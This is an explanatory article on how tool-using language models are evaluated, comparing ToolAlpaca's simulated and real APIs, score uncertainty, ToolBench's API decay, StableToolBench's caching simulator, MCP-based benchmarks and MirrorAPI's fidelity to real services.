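Some of the services also require an access key. The task supplies it in a line after the user's request, and the model has to copy it into every call. A finished product would normally keep the key in its own code rather than include it in the prompt, so this part of the test is a little artificial.

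Anyone who wants to repeat the test has to register with the services for API keys, according to Tang and colleagues' code notes. Some later researchers have used only the simulated tasks. Iskander and colleagues left out the real subset because they lacked detailed instructions for it. *Hammer* (2024), on tool-calling models small enough to run on a user's device, used only the 100 simulated examples.

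Real services can also return more text than a small model can process. Nager.Date's response about Australia was too long, so the program saved it to a file and prompted the model to call a helper function, `retrievalDataFromFile`, with the file's location and a question. The helper returned a numbered list of 21 holidays, with notes on which states observe them. The list reads like a summary, so a language model may have written it.

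The model's final answer included all 21 holidays but left out the states, so Labour Day appears four times, on four different dates, with no explanation. This could confuse someone planning a business trip, though an Australian would probably understand it.

### The scores

GPT-4 graded both subsets by the same rules. The table gives the overall scores.

| Model | Simulated tools | Real APIs | Difference |
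|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 72.8% | −2.2 |
| ToolAlpaca-13B | 70.0% | 61.4% | −8.6 |
| ToolAlpaca-7B | 60.0% | 55.3% | −4.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0% | 12.3% | −3.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.0% | 7.9% | −9.1 |

Training raised the 13B model's score by 49 points on real APIs, compared with 54 on simulated tools. The 7B model gained slightly more on real APIs, 47 points against 43. If the models had learned only to exploit quirks of ChatGPT's simulated tools, their gains on real APIs should have been much smaller. But GPT-3.5's score dropped so little on real APIs that its lead over the 13B model grew from 5.0 points to 11.4.

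The separate grades for calls and answers suggest that the trained models' answers got worse on real APIs more than their calls did. The 7B model made correct calls in 63.0% of the simulated tasks and 63.2% of the real ones, but its share of satisfactory answers fell from 69.0% to 57.9%. The 13B model's share of correct calls fell by 3.3 percentage points and its share of satisfactory answers by 5.5.

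On simulated tools, the 13B model gave an acceptable answer whenever it made the right calls. On the real APIs, it made the right calls but gave a poor answer in six tasks. The 7B model did this in three simulated tasks and nine real ones, and GPT-3.5 did it in two and three. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. ChatGPT had the user's request as input when it wrote each simulated response. A real service returns whatever its designers chose, which may be long, oddly organized or not quite what the user asked about, and the model has to detect these problems.

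Only GPT-4 graded the solutions for the real-API subset. On simulated tools, people accepted 13 more of the 7B model's 100 solutions than GPT-4 did, so the scores on real APIs could also be too low.

### How much of the drop could be chance?

A score on about 100 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on a much larger set of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to measure the uncertainty. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

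SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For the 13B model, this gives 70.0% ± 9.0 on the simulated tools and 61.4% ± 8.9 on the real APIs.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Here it is about 6.5 points, so the drop of 8.6 points has a margin of error of 12.7 points. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 4.

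Even this margin is too narrow, because the formula treats every task as an independent draw. The real subset's 114 tasks share eleven tools, and if a model misreads one tool's documentation, it may fail all ten or so of that tool's tasks together. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives their usual correction, which multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

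1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of tasks per tool and ρ measures how alike the results for one tool are. If ρ is 0, the tasks are independent and nothing changes. If it is 1, each tool counts as a single task. Tang and colleagues don't report scores for each tool, so the true value is unknown, but a modest 0.2 would widen the margin on the drop from 12.7 points to about 21.

The correction is itself unreliable with so few tools. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at around 50 clusters, and adjustments based on fewer tend to be too small.

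In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the standard formula at all for small tests. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One alternative they recommend, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 52% to 70% for the 13B model's real score. The standard formula gives almost the same range, so for this score the choice of formula matters much less than the clustering.

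The gain over Vicuna holds despite all of this. On the real APIs, it is 49.1 points, with a margin of error of 10.8 points before any correction. The largest clustering effect Miller reports roughly tripled the standard error, on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Tripling the margin here would still leave a clear gain.

GPT-3.5's lead on the real APIs is harder to judge. Treating the two scores as independent gives a lead of 11.4 ± 12.1 points, a range that just includes zero. But both models attempted the same tasks, and if they tended to fail the same ones, the margin of error is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, for example, it would be 8.6 points, and the range would no longer include zero. The paper gives only totals, not the task-by-task results needed to calculate the actual correlation.

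GPT-3.5's lead over the 13B model grew from 5.0 points to 11.4, but that growth could easily be due to chance. Even assuming a correlation of 0.5 in both tests and no clustering, the 6.4-point increase has a margin of error of about 12 points. GPT-3.5 was probably better at these tasks, but the test can't show that moving to real APIs widened the gap.

### A rate for one day, and the wrong Denver

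Tang and colleagues picked three runs to illustrate their model's ability to use real APIs. One is the run about Australian holidays. The other two, on exchange rates and the weather, both contain mistakes that are easy to miss because every call returned a success code.

In the exchange-rate run described earlier, the model gives a business owner the July 1 rate as the average for July. It could have requested the rates for all 31 days and averaged them, or told the user that it had only one day's rate. July 1, 2023 was also a Saturday, when the main currency markets are closed, so the figure may be a rate from June.

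The model misinterpreted the number that CurrencyBeacon returned. The API had returned exactly what the model requested, and a simulated service would probably have returned a similar number, so using a real API did nothing to prevent the mistake.

The failure in the weather run depended more on the service. A user planning to drive from New York to Los Angeles the following week asks about severe weather in major cities along the way, such as Chicago, Denver and Las Vegas. The model puts "New York, Chicago, Denver, Las Vegas" into a single call to weatherstack. The service apparently treats this as one place and returns the weather for Denver, in the region of New York. The coordinates it returns are in New York State, about 2,500 kilometres from Denver, Colorado.

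The model treats this as the Denver on the route and reports that the city is misty and 17°C. Because the response covers only one place, the model then queries Chicago and Las Vegas separately and gets usable results for both. But it never queries Denver again, even though the first response included the region, the coordinates and a New York time zone.

The final answer also leaves out New York and gives the current weather, although the user had asked about the following week. The public list of APIs describes weatherstack as a source of real-time and historical data, so a forecast may not have been available. If so, the model should have told the user.

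Someone writing a simulated weather tool probably wouldn't think of a Denver in New York State. Given the same four cities, ChatGPT would probably have returned an error or plausible weather for the cities the user had in mind. A model trained only on such responses has rarely needed to check that a response is about the right place.

### A check that ran in training but not in testing

When Tang and colleagues generated their training data, ordinary code rejected malformed calls before they reached the simulated tool. *ToolReflection* (Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues, 2025) reports that this format check was switched off in the project's evaluation code. In the simulated test, a malformed call therefore went to the language model standing in for the tool, which could still write a plausible response.

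When Polyakov and colleagues turned on the check, scores fell on the simulated subset but not on the real one. This is expected, since a real service rejects many faulty calls itself.

They don't say how large the effect was. But if the published results came from the same code, the simulated scores are somewhat too high, and part of the 13B model's 8.6-point drop may be due to lenient simulated tools. The check would have mattered less for a model that made few formatting mistakes, and if GPT-3.5 made few, that could help explain why it lost so little.

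The simulated tools could also be too strict. Polyakov and colleagues found that the language model sometimes treated examples in the documentation as a complete list. If the documentation gave the possible colours as "cyan, yellow, etc", the simulated tool might reject a correct call that used another colour.

The real subset has its own problem, which Polyakov and colleagues illustrate with a task about Chuck Norris. A user wants a music-related joke for a blog post. The standard answer is to call `jokes_random_category_get` with "music" as the category, but the real service returns a 404 error, meaning that the address wasn't found. A model they had trained made this call, received the error, and tried `jokes_search_get` instead, which returned a Chuck Norris joke about music.

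Under GPT-4's grading rules, a model that went straight to the search function could fail for skipping the call in the standard answer, even though it would get the user a joke. A model that first made the useless call and then recovered could pass. A simulated version of the service would have hidden the problem, because the language model simulating it would most likely have followed the documentation and supplied a joke about music.

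### Training a model on its own mistakes

Polyakov and colleagues thought that models could make better use of error messages if they had practised on their own mistakes. They split ToolAlpaca's training data by tool, using 2,261 examples for ordinary training and setting aside 1,676. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on the first part, then had it attempt the tasks and collected the calls that the format check rejected. Each new training example contained the faulty call, the error message, short reasoning about what had gone wrong, and the correct call.

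The researchers also rewrote the format check's messages to look like the errors that web services return. In their experiments, the model needed this change to learn to handle formatting errors from real tools.

They trained on these examples in two ways. They either continued training the existing model on the corrections and a sample of the original data, or started again from Vicuna with the corrections mixed into the original data. They tried each method with corrections from only the set-aside tools and with corrections from all the tools. The baseline was trained on the same 2,261 ordinary examples without corrections, and the format check was on for every simulated test.

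| Training | Simulated tools | Real APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.0% | 35.1% |
| Continued, corrections from set-aside tools | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Continued, corrections from all tools | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Restarted, corrections from set-aside tools | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Restarted, corrections from all tools | 49.0% | 45.6% |

All four versions of the model beat the baseline on both subsets. The improvements Polyakov and colleagues report, 14 points on simulated tools and 10.5 on real APIs, are the best results of two different versions. The first gained 8.8 points on the real APIs, and the second gained only 7 in simulation.

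They suspect that the 56% reflects behaviour that works only in the simulated test. If so, a developer choosing between the versions by their simulated scores would have picked the wrong one. However, the two restarted versions differ by seven tasks on one test and two on the other, so chance could easily account for the change in order.

Some of the improvement may also have come from extra data. Every version with corrections was trained on tools in the set-aside part, which the baseline had never seen. Tang and colleagues had found that training on more varied tools raised scores. A baseline trained on ordinary examples from those set-aside tools would have shown how much the error messages contributed.

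The baseline is also far below the original ToolAlpaca-7B, which scored 60.0% on simulated tools and 55.3% on real APIs. The format check is probably not the main reason for the 18-point difference in simulation, because the score on real APIs, which the check didn't affect, was 20 points lower. The smaller training set probably explains some of the gap, and the services or the GPT-4 judge may also have changed by 2025.

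### Valid calls that are still wrong

Polyakov and colleagues built a second test with real tools, this time starting from GPT4Tools, the 2023 project that trained small models to use image tools. They wrote 89 tasks for five working services that convert units and times, look up places, analyse nutrition and list flights. Each model had three attempts at each task. In the harder version, the documentation included no examples of how to call the tools.

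A model trained only on GPT4Tools' examples succeeded in 6.7% of the harder tasks. Polyakov and colleagues then had ChatGPT invent 141 more tools and write 636 examples of their use. Adding these examples to the training data raised the model's success rate to 40.4%. This is further evidence that practice with a variety of made-up tools can help a small model use real ones.

That model did no better on its third attempt than on its first. When its training data also included error corrections, it succeeded in 44.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 62.9% by the last. About four-fifths of the 22.5-point improvement therefore came from recovering after a mistake.

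Error messages help much less when a call is valid but wrong. Polyakov and colleagues give an example much like the Denver case. A model that had to find the coordinates of Rue de l'Église in Paris passed only the street name to the service, which returned a Rue de l'Église in the town of Boësses. After training on corrections, the share of tasks that ended with an error message fell from 51% to 25%, while the share that ended with a wrong call and no error message rose from 9% to 12%.

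## Why did some later benchmarks simulate APIs while others avoided it?

Some researchers who had built benchmarks on live APIs turned to simulation to keep their scores reproducible, because many of the services soon stopped working. Others distrusted simulation because a language model simulating a tool has no real data and may respond differently each time. They wrote working tools or ran real ones under controlled conditions, and the best-known agent tests of 2026 take this approach. ToolAlpaca's test tasks are also still used, but usually without any tools.

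### ToolBench's live APIs

Qin and colleagues raised the main objection to ToolAlpaca within two months of its release. ToolAlpaca had not executed any real APIs at that point, and they argued that real responses matter because a model uses them to plan its next step.

Qin and colleagues took the APIs for ToolBench, their alternative, from RapidAPI, a marketplace where a single key gives developers access to thousands of services. They collected 53,190 APIs and discarded more than two-thirds of them, partly because some returned only errors. The finished dataset drew on 469,585 real calls to the remaining 16,464.

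The researchers didn't write a standard answer for each test task, partly because they knew that the responses would change over time. Instead, ChatGPT judged whether an agent had completed each task, and the agent's pass rate was the share of tasks judged complete. Tang and colleagues later wrote standard answers for their own test tasks.

### Half a year later

For *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues checked in early 2024 how many of ToolBench's APIs still worked. The group included Qin and several others who had built ToolBench. They had GPT-4 write calls to the APIs and sorted the responses by keyword. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

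That figure understates how reliable the services were. Of the 9,153 failures, 4,247 came from errors in the local processing of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues fixed for their own benchmark. If all of those APIs would have worked without these errors, the success rate would have been about 70%. The other 30% failed for reasons such as lost connections, missing addresses, changed parameters and refused access. Some of these failures may have been temporary, since the researchers counted time-outs and rate limits as lost connections, but 30% is still a high failure rate for a benchmark less than a year old.

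Guo and colleagues also could not reproduce all of the published scores. ToolLLaMA, which Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench, originally passed 57.0% of one group of tasks, and GPT-3.5 passed 54.5%. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings, ToolLLaMA passed 34.0% and GPT-3.5 passed 53.2%. Broken APIs alone don't easily explain why ToolLLaMA lost 23 points and GPT-3.5 only one, because both models used the same services.

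The judge was part of the problem, because under ToolBench's rules an agent passed any task the judge considered unsolvable, whatever its answer. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks three times with each of two search methods. In one, the agent followed a single line of reasoning, and in the other it could go back and try a different branch. Branching raised the average pass rate from 34% to 51%. But the judge found that the agent had solved the task in only 59 of 600 attempts with branching, compared with 55 without it. Most of the apparent improvement arose because the judge called twice as many tasks unsolvable when the agent used branching, even though the tasks were identical.

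### A cache, a live call, then GPT-4

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tools and many of its tasks but puts a server between the agent and the APIs. When the agent makes a call, the server first searches a cache for an earlier call to the same function with the same arguments. It returns the stored response if it finds one and otherwise tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 writes a response based on the API's documentation and up to five real calls with their responses. The server then stores whatever the agent received, so the next identical call gets the same response.

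GPT-4 had better information for simulating APIs than ToolAlpaca's tool executor did, because the documentation it received described real services and the examples showed what those services had returned. When the cache held no usable calls for an API, however, GPT-4 had only the documentation.

The order of the steps can also preserve mistakes. If a service is temporarily down, GPT-4 may invent a response, which the server stores. Later agents that make the same call will get that response even after the service recovers.

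By February 2024, the cache held 164,980 responses, 83% of them from Guo and colleagues' own experiments. It covered about 97% of calls from rerun agents whose earlier calls had already been cached, and 76% to 91% of calls from newer models. With only ToolBench's original records, it would have covered less than 12%. A cache like this therefore has to be updated regularly as agents change.

To test the server, the researchers disabled some of the tools that still worked. Scores dropped considerably as more tools were disabled without the server. With it, GPT-4 replaced the disabled tools, and scores barely changed. The table shows results for three models that used the branching method.

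| Model | No tools disabled | Half disabled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 68.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2% | 74.2% |

Guo and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and search method, and disabling half the tools changed every score by less than two points.

This is good evidence that the server makes scores repeatable, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. Many APIs had failed before the experiment began, so it compared a partly simulated set of tools with a more heavily simulated one. GPT-4 also had instructions to leave the error field empty and return something useful, even if the real examples were mostly error messages. The simulated replacement for a disabled tool was therefore supposed never to fail, and an agent that sent it a faulty call could still get a helpful response.

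Guo and colleagues also changed the grading. They used three language models to decide which of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks were solvable, which left 765, and replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge. On 50 answers that people had also graded, GPT-4 agreed with the human grade on 37 and GPT-3.5 on 34.

### Simulating everything in advance

Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024), in *SEAL*, agreed that ToolBench was unstable but objected that simulating APIs on demand brings random variation back. A language model asked twice for tomorrow's weather in New York, for example, may give two different forecasts. Their own test system builds on StableToolBench's approach. It uses GPT-4 to simulate every API, including those that still work, and caches all the responses. Kim and colleagues accept that some of the information will be made up, because they consider consistent tool behavior more important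 for a benchmark.

A cache only covers calls that someone has made before. If a new agent words a search differently, the simulator has to generate a new response. This could happen often, since between 9% and 24% of newer models' calls were missing from the cache in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

Kim and colleagues' results also show that a pass rate can be much higher than the accuracy of the underlying calls. On 2,019 ToolBench tasks, GPT-4 made 59% of the expected calls and got 44% of the arguments exactly right, yet the model judge passed 76% of its final answers. Part of the gap may come from the reference calls, which Kim and colleagues describe as somewhat outdated and unreliable. Agents can also find valid solutions that the reference doesn't include. But a simulator that returns something plausible for almost any call would produce the same pattern, and these figures aren't enough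 to distinguish between the explanations.

### Writing the tools by hand

API-Bank (Li et al., 2023) avoids both dead services and improvised responses by using 73 working tools that engineers built for the project. According to the survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), the engineers built and deployed all the tools in one framework. A benchmark's owners can keep such tools unchanged for as long as they like. The drawback is scale, since ToolBench has more than 200 times as many APIs.

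Hand-written code can also keep track of changes between calls, which a cache of responses can't do. If the tools share a database, cancelling a booking removes it from every later list of bookings.

τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, uses coded tools of this kind, with a language model playing the customer. Its successor, τ²-bench, has 13 tools for a shop and 12 for an airline, according to *Gecko* (2026). About half of them can change orders, reservations or customer records.

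*Gecko* is itself a simulator, and agents can use its feedback to improve their calls. Its experiments on τ²-bench suggest that a simulator is less helpful without access to the data. In one version, a language model simulated all the tools. In the other, read-only tools queried the benchmark's actual database, and the simulator handled only the tools that make changes. Both versions improved GPT-5-mini's results, but the second helped more because lookups returned real data rather than simulated data.

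A stored state also makes grading easier, because a program can check whether the right booking was removed. ToolSandbox, another stateful benchmark, includes requests with missing information and tools that depend on one another in ways the user doesn't mention. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) regraded ToolSandbox runs from their saved state without running the tools again. For ToolBottleneckBench's own tasks, one program generates them the same way each time and another grades them exactly.

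All of this takes programming work, which limits how many fields a benchmark can cover. The programmers also decide which errors can occur, so an agent tested on their simulated airline will encounter the odd behaviour of a real airline's system only if someone thought to include it.

### Running servers under a common protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, gave benchmark builders another way to use real tools. Under this standard, programs called servers list their tools for a model and carry out its calls. Some servers pass calls to online services, while others work with files or software on the same machine.

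*LiveMCPBench* (2025) argues that ToolBench's real APIs often became unusable because they changed frequently, and that MCP solves this by offering a stable, uniform interface. The benchmark's servers can also do things that API benchmarks had mostly left out, such as editing local files.

The argument is strongest for servers that run entirely on the test machine. MCP standardizes how a model reaches a tool, but a weather server still depends on an outside weather service. If that service closes or starts charging, the server will fail just as a ToolBench API would.

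*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks and uses 36 production servers with 220 tools in total. The servers connect to live services, so an agent may run into real problems such as rate limits, results spread over several pages and temporary failures. To keep conditions as constant as possible, the benchmark runs fixed versions of the servers in containers (isolated software environments) and restarts them between runs. The data and services they connect to can still change, so MCP-Atlas could have some of the same instability as ToolBench.

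People wrote the tasks in *MCP-Atlas*, according to Scale AI, and most require several servers. A typical task takes three to six calls, and in about a third of tasks a later action depends on what an earlier call returned. Half the tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. *MCP-Atlas* does not grade agents by comparing their calls with a fixed sequence, because an agent may find another valid solution.

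*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) places benchmarks on a scale from fully simulated to fully realistic. Tests in the middle connect agents to real APIs but start from artificial conditions, such as a mailbox with three invented messages. A real search tool is much easier to use when there is so little to search. The paper's own benchmark combines 604 real tools from 32 applications with more realistic starting conditions.

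Some MCP benchmarks still simulate tool responses. *ETOM* (2025) does so to make its results fully reproducible and to spare researchers from obtaining private keys for each platform. Building the whole benchmark cost about $500. *ETOM* acknowledges that the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can plan and coordinate calls across servers, and much less whether it can extract information from messy responses. Simulation seems a reasonable choice for that purpose.

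Personal apps are harder to test live because the agent would need access to somebody's account. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates these apps with code based on how the real ones behaved.

### What developers report in 2026

Most agent scores that AI companies and independent evaluators now publish come from tools that actually run. LLM Stats' *MCP Atlas* page listed scores for 18 models in May 2026, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In June, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* listed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.3% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 77.0%. Each developer had used its own test setup, so the 0.3-point gap between the first two is not evidence that either is better.

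Coded environments are also in regular use. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, included the telecom section of τ²-bench in its main index, as *Behold Mythos!* reported in June 2026. The same index included Terminal-Bench Hard, where agents work at a computer's command line.

Tests of coding, the most prominent use of agents, usually need little simulation because the agent's tools are mostly ordinary programs that can run on the test machine. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, lists two coding tests first in its comparison of models, and also includes a test of scientific research and one of business workflows.

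The benchmark results that developers publicize now come mostly from executable tools rather than tools simulated by a language model. Both hand-written tools and live servers remain in use. Hand-written tools are easier to keep constant, while live servers expose agents to failures that a programmer might not have thought of.

Academic practice is more mixed. ToolBench is still in use, and *ToolGate* (2026) calls it widely adopted. Given what Guo and colleagues found, a new ToolBench score is hard to compare with one from 2023 unless the researchers explain how their system handled APIs that had stopped working.

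### ToolAlpaca's test without its tools

Researchers who train models to write function calls have kept using ToolAlpaca's test tasks but have changed what the test measures. The model receives a request and a list of functions and writes the calls it would make. A program compares the model's calls with the reference calls, without executing them or using a language model to simulate the tool.

*JTPRO* (2026), which uses this kind of grading on other datasets, explains that security rules, access controls and rate limits can make it impractical to run the real tools, and that some tools return different results each time. It adds that comparing calls avoids these problems and costs almost nothing.

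*Hammer* scored its models on the 100 simulated tasks in this way in 2024. It used F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and superfluous items:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's items that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference items that the model produced. GPT-4 scored 88.6 for function names, but only 66.7 when the parameters had to match as well. The 7-billion-parameter version of Hammer scored 82.3 and 59.9. Tang and colleagues' models had also struggled more with values than with functions.

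But an exact comparison can reject calls that would have worked. In the holidays example, a model that wrote "JP" for the country would fail if the reference had "Japan", though a simulated tool might well have accepted either. ToolAlpaca's original judge could be more flexible than an exact comparison.

*Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) relaxed the comparison slightly, so that "fatigue" could match "fatigued", though "JP" would still fail to match. Relaxing the comparison changed scores by only 2–3% on the four benchmarks the paper used, which suggests that trivial differences in wording cause few of the failures.

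Comparing calls also doesn't test anything the model does after a call, such as reading the response, noticing an error or reporting the result to the user. A task whose second call needs an ID returned by the first is awkward to test this way, because the model never receives the ID. The comparison would also miss at least part of the exchange-rate and Denver mistakes described earlier.

The practice continued into 2026. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used ToolAlpaca as one of five tests for small models that learn from tasks they generate themselves. It compared the structure of each call, including the function name, parameters and values, with the reference. Training raised the ToolAlpaca score of its main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 36.0% to 47.4%.

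Acikgoz and colleagues don't say which subset of ToolAlpaca they used, but every score they report on it corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 114, the size of the real subset. This strongly suggests that they used the real subset. If so, they took tasks that Tang and colleagues wrote to test models on live services and used them in a test that calls no services.

The main model's improvement amounts to 13 more correct answers on 114 tasks. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the same base model on four existing datasets, and the resulting models scored between 45.6% and 51.8% on ToolAlpaca, a spread of seven tasks. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test is of little use for ranking the datasets.

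A "ToolAlpaca score" can therefore refer to different tests. *Hammer* used 100 tasks, *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* used 103, and Acikgoz and colleagues apparently used 114. Some papers report F1, while others report the share of correct answers. None of these scores can be compared directly with Tang and colleagues' scores, which came from complete conversations with working or simulated tools.

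### Real, online or impossible to run?

Later papers also disagree about what ToolAlpaca's tools are. Qin and colleagues classed them as not real. Guo and colleagues grouped ToolAlpaca with benchmarks that have large collections of online tools, and *LiveMCPBench* lists it as a collection of real-world APIs that cannot execute actual calls. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* cites the public list on GitHub as the source of the APIs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ToolAlpaca as a benchmark with more than 3,938 instances from 400 APIs and doesn't mention that a language model simulated them.

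Each description is partly accurate, because ToolAlpaca gave invented tools the names of real services. Only the eleven APIs in the real subset could execute calls. The 3,938 instances are training examples, not test cases.

ToolAlpaca's influence on later simulators is harder to establish than the reuse of its tasks. StableToolBench's simulator works much like ToolAlpaca's tool executor, but Guo and colleagues cite ToolAlpaca for its training method and its collection of tools, and they present their simulator as a fix for ToolBench. Kim and colleagues credit StableToolBench. The simulators may be similar because anyone with a capable language model and a broken API could think of the same solution.

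## How closely do simulated responses match real ones?

Simulated responses usually look right, but they often differ from what the real service would return, especially when a call should fail or change stored data. These differences can raise or lower an agent's score, and people who judge responses one at a time tend to miss them. The closest matches have come from simulators built on recorded calls to real services or on the services' own code.

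### An invented temperature

Plausibility is how much a simulated response looks like something the real API could return, and fidelity is how closely it matches what the API would return to the same request. For example, if an agent asks a simulated weather service for the temperature in Boston, the language model behind it might return 14°C when the real service would return 9°C. That response is plausible, because the real service could return 14°C for Boston on another day, but it isn't faithful.

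Guo and colleagues also use the weather as an example, and argue that a benchmark's simulator needs to return only a reasonable temperature, not the real one. That is enough for many tests, such as those that check whether an agent picks the right function, passes the right city and reports the number it receives.

A simulated tool must return real values, such as the actual temperature, if the test checks whether users get true information. Exact values matter little when the test is meant to predict how often an agent will succeed with the real service. The simulation then needs to match which calls the service rejects, what its error messages contain, and whether a cancelled booking stays cancelled, because the agent's next step depends on these.

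### Seventy pairs of responses

To test how realistic StableToolBench's GPT-4 simulator was, Guo and colleagues took 70 APIs that still worked and paired a real response from each with a simulated response to the same call. Three annotators read a description of the API's functions and decided which response looked more like a real one overall, which kept more closely to the documented format, and which better fulfilled the request.

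The annotators could not reliably pick out the real response. They often called a tie, and when they did choose, they more often mistook the simulated response for the real one.

That preference suggests that the simulated responses differed from the real ones, since the annotators would have had no reason to prefer perfect copies. They apparently noticed the differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. GPT-4 wrote its responses from the documentation, and the annotators used the same documentation to judge format and relevance. By that standard, a real service looks worse when it leaves fields blank or returns something undocumented.

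In a second check, one person compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation and found 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% unclear. This is close to the 92% that ToolAlpaca's annotator had accepted, and both figures measure plausibility. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, longer tasks could often include a faulty response. If each response independently had a 10% chance of a fault, a task with five calls would have a 41% chance of including at least one.

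Guo and colleagues also made five different calls to each of 60 simulated APIs, and only two APIs gave the same response twice, so the simulator was not relying on stock responses. But a real service may well return the same error to several bad calls, so varied responses alone are not evidence that the simulator behaves like the real APIs.

### Training a simulator on real calls

A year later, some of the same researchers described a significant gap between simulated and real APIs. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, they tried to close it by training a model, MirrorAPI, on real API responses.

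The researchers needed many varied requests. Language models wrote mostly simple ones when asked directly, so the researchers had a model first describe a situation in which someone would use the API, then write requests to suit it. They sent 200 requests to each available API on the RapidAPI marketplace and recorded the responses. They discarded most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of missing or incorrect parameters, so the simulator could learn when to return an error.

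Two further steps made the data less like the real services. GPT-4o removed pairs in which the response didn't match the API's documentation, although real services don't always match theirs. It also wrote extra pairs, partly because some APIs had few examples. The final dataset had 95,872 request-response pairs from about 7,500 APIs, and nearly all the pairs were used for training.

The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these pairs. For about 44,000 of them, OpenAI's o1-preview had also written an explanation of how the API might work internally. MirrorAPI learned to write either the response alone or an explanation followed by the response. Its responses were closer to the real ones when it skipped the explanation, but leaving the explanations out of training made it slightly worse on new APIs.

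To measure fidelity, the researchers used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared runs of words. In its usual form it is

BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the simulated response that also occur in the real one, and B is a penalty for responses that are too short. The scores here run from 0 to 100. BLEU is a crude measure for API data. A wrong temperature in a long weather report barely lowers the score, while listing the right fields in a different order can lower it a lot.

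A second measure was the similarity between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing each response's meaning. Finally, GPT-4o rated each simulated response for consistency with the documentation and the request. It was shown the real response but instructed not to judge similarity to it, so its rating is closer to a measure of plausibility.

The table shows results for APIs that were not in MirrorAPI's training data.

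| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls: BLEU | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| Successful calls: embedding similarity | 63.1 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
| Successful calls: rating out of 10 | 5.93 | 7.67 | 6.86 |
| Failed calls: BLEU | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |
| Failed calls: embedding similarity | 36.0 | 37.2 | 94.1 |
| Failed calls: rating out of 10 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 8.28 |

On successful calls, o1-preview's responses were rated the most plausible, but MirrorAPI's were closer to the real ones. Choosing a simulator by that rating alone would therefore have meant picking the less faithful one.

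The difference was much larger on failed calls. The low ratings for GPT-4o and o1-preview suggest that they often returned useful-looking data when the real service had returned an error. This may be partly because of their instructions. MirrorAPI's standard prompt, like the one for StableToolBench's simulator, discourages returning errors, and they may have received the same prompt.

MirrorAPI could have scored 89.9 without identifying why each call failed, because error messages are often short and formulaic, and its training data included thousands of them. The 100 failed calls in this test also came from only 22 APIs.

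On successful calls, MirrorAPI's BLEU score was between 74 and 86 for APIs in its training data and 35.6 for new APIs. Much of its fidelity therefore came from training on particular services. Similarly, its score on recorded calls from StableToolBench rose from 27.1 to 84.9 after further training on data from that benchmark.

### The same agents in three environments

Similarity scores don't show whether the differences affect how an agent performs, so the researchers ran the same agents on the same 158 requests with the real APIs, with simulations by GPT-4o, and with simulations by MirrorAPI.

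Many of the real APIs behind StableToolBench's tasks no longer worked, so GPT-4o wrote new requests that each combined two to five available APIs. One sample request was for cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten, along with a hotel in Houston for a party. The researchers removed requests that were unsolvable or used APIs that failed during trial runs.

The agents were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA, each tested with two search methods. All six combinations scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real APIs, and clearly lower when GPT-4o simulated the APIs. The paper shows these results only as bar charts, so the exact gaps are not available. Pass rates were low in all three environments, and the chart's axis is marked only up to 30%.

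This is the most useful comparison of the group because it measures what a benchmark is for, but it somewhat favours MirrorAPI. The researchers drew the requests from all the available APIs, and nearly all the APIs they had collected were in MirrorAPI's training data, so the simulator had probably been trained on most of these services. They also ran each agent only once, and the error bars on pass rates cover repeated grading of the same runs. With 158 requests, a pass rate of 30% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the comparison could easily have missed small differences between MirrorAPI and the real services.

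Filtering out the requests with broken APIs also means neither simulator had to reproduce an outage. The researchers acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't simulate connection problems, which agents have to handle in practice.

### Too lenient and too harsh

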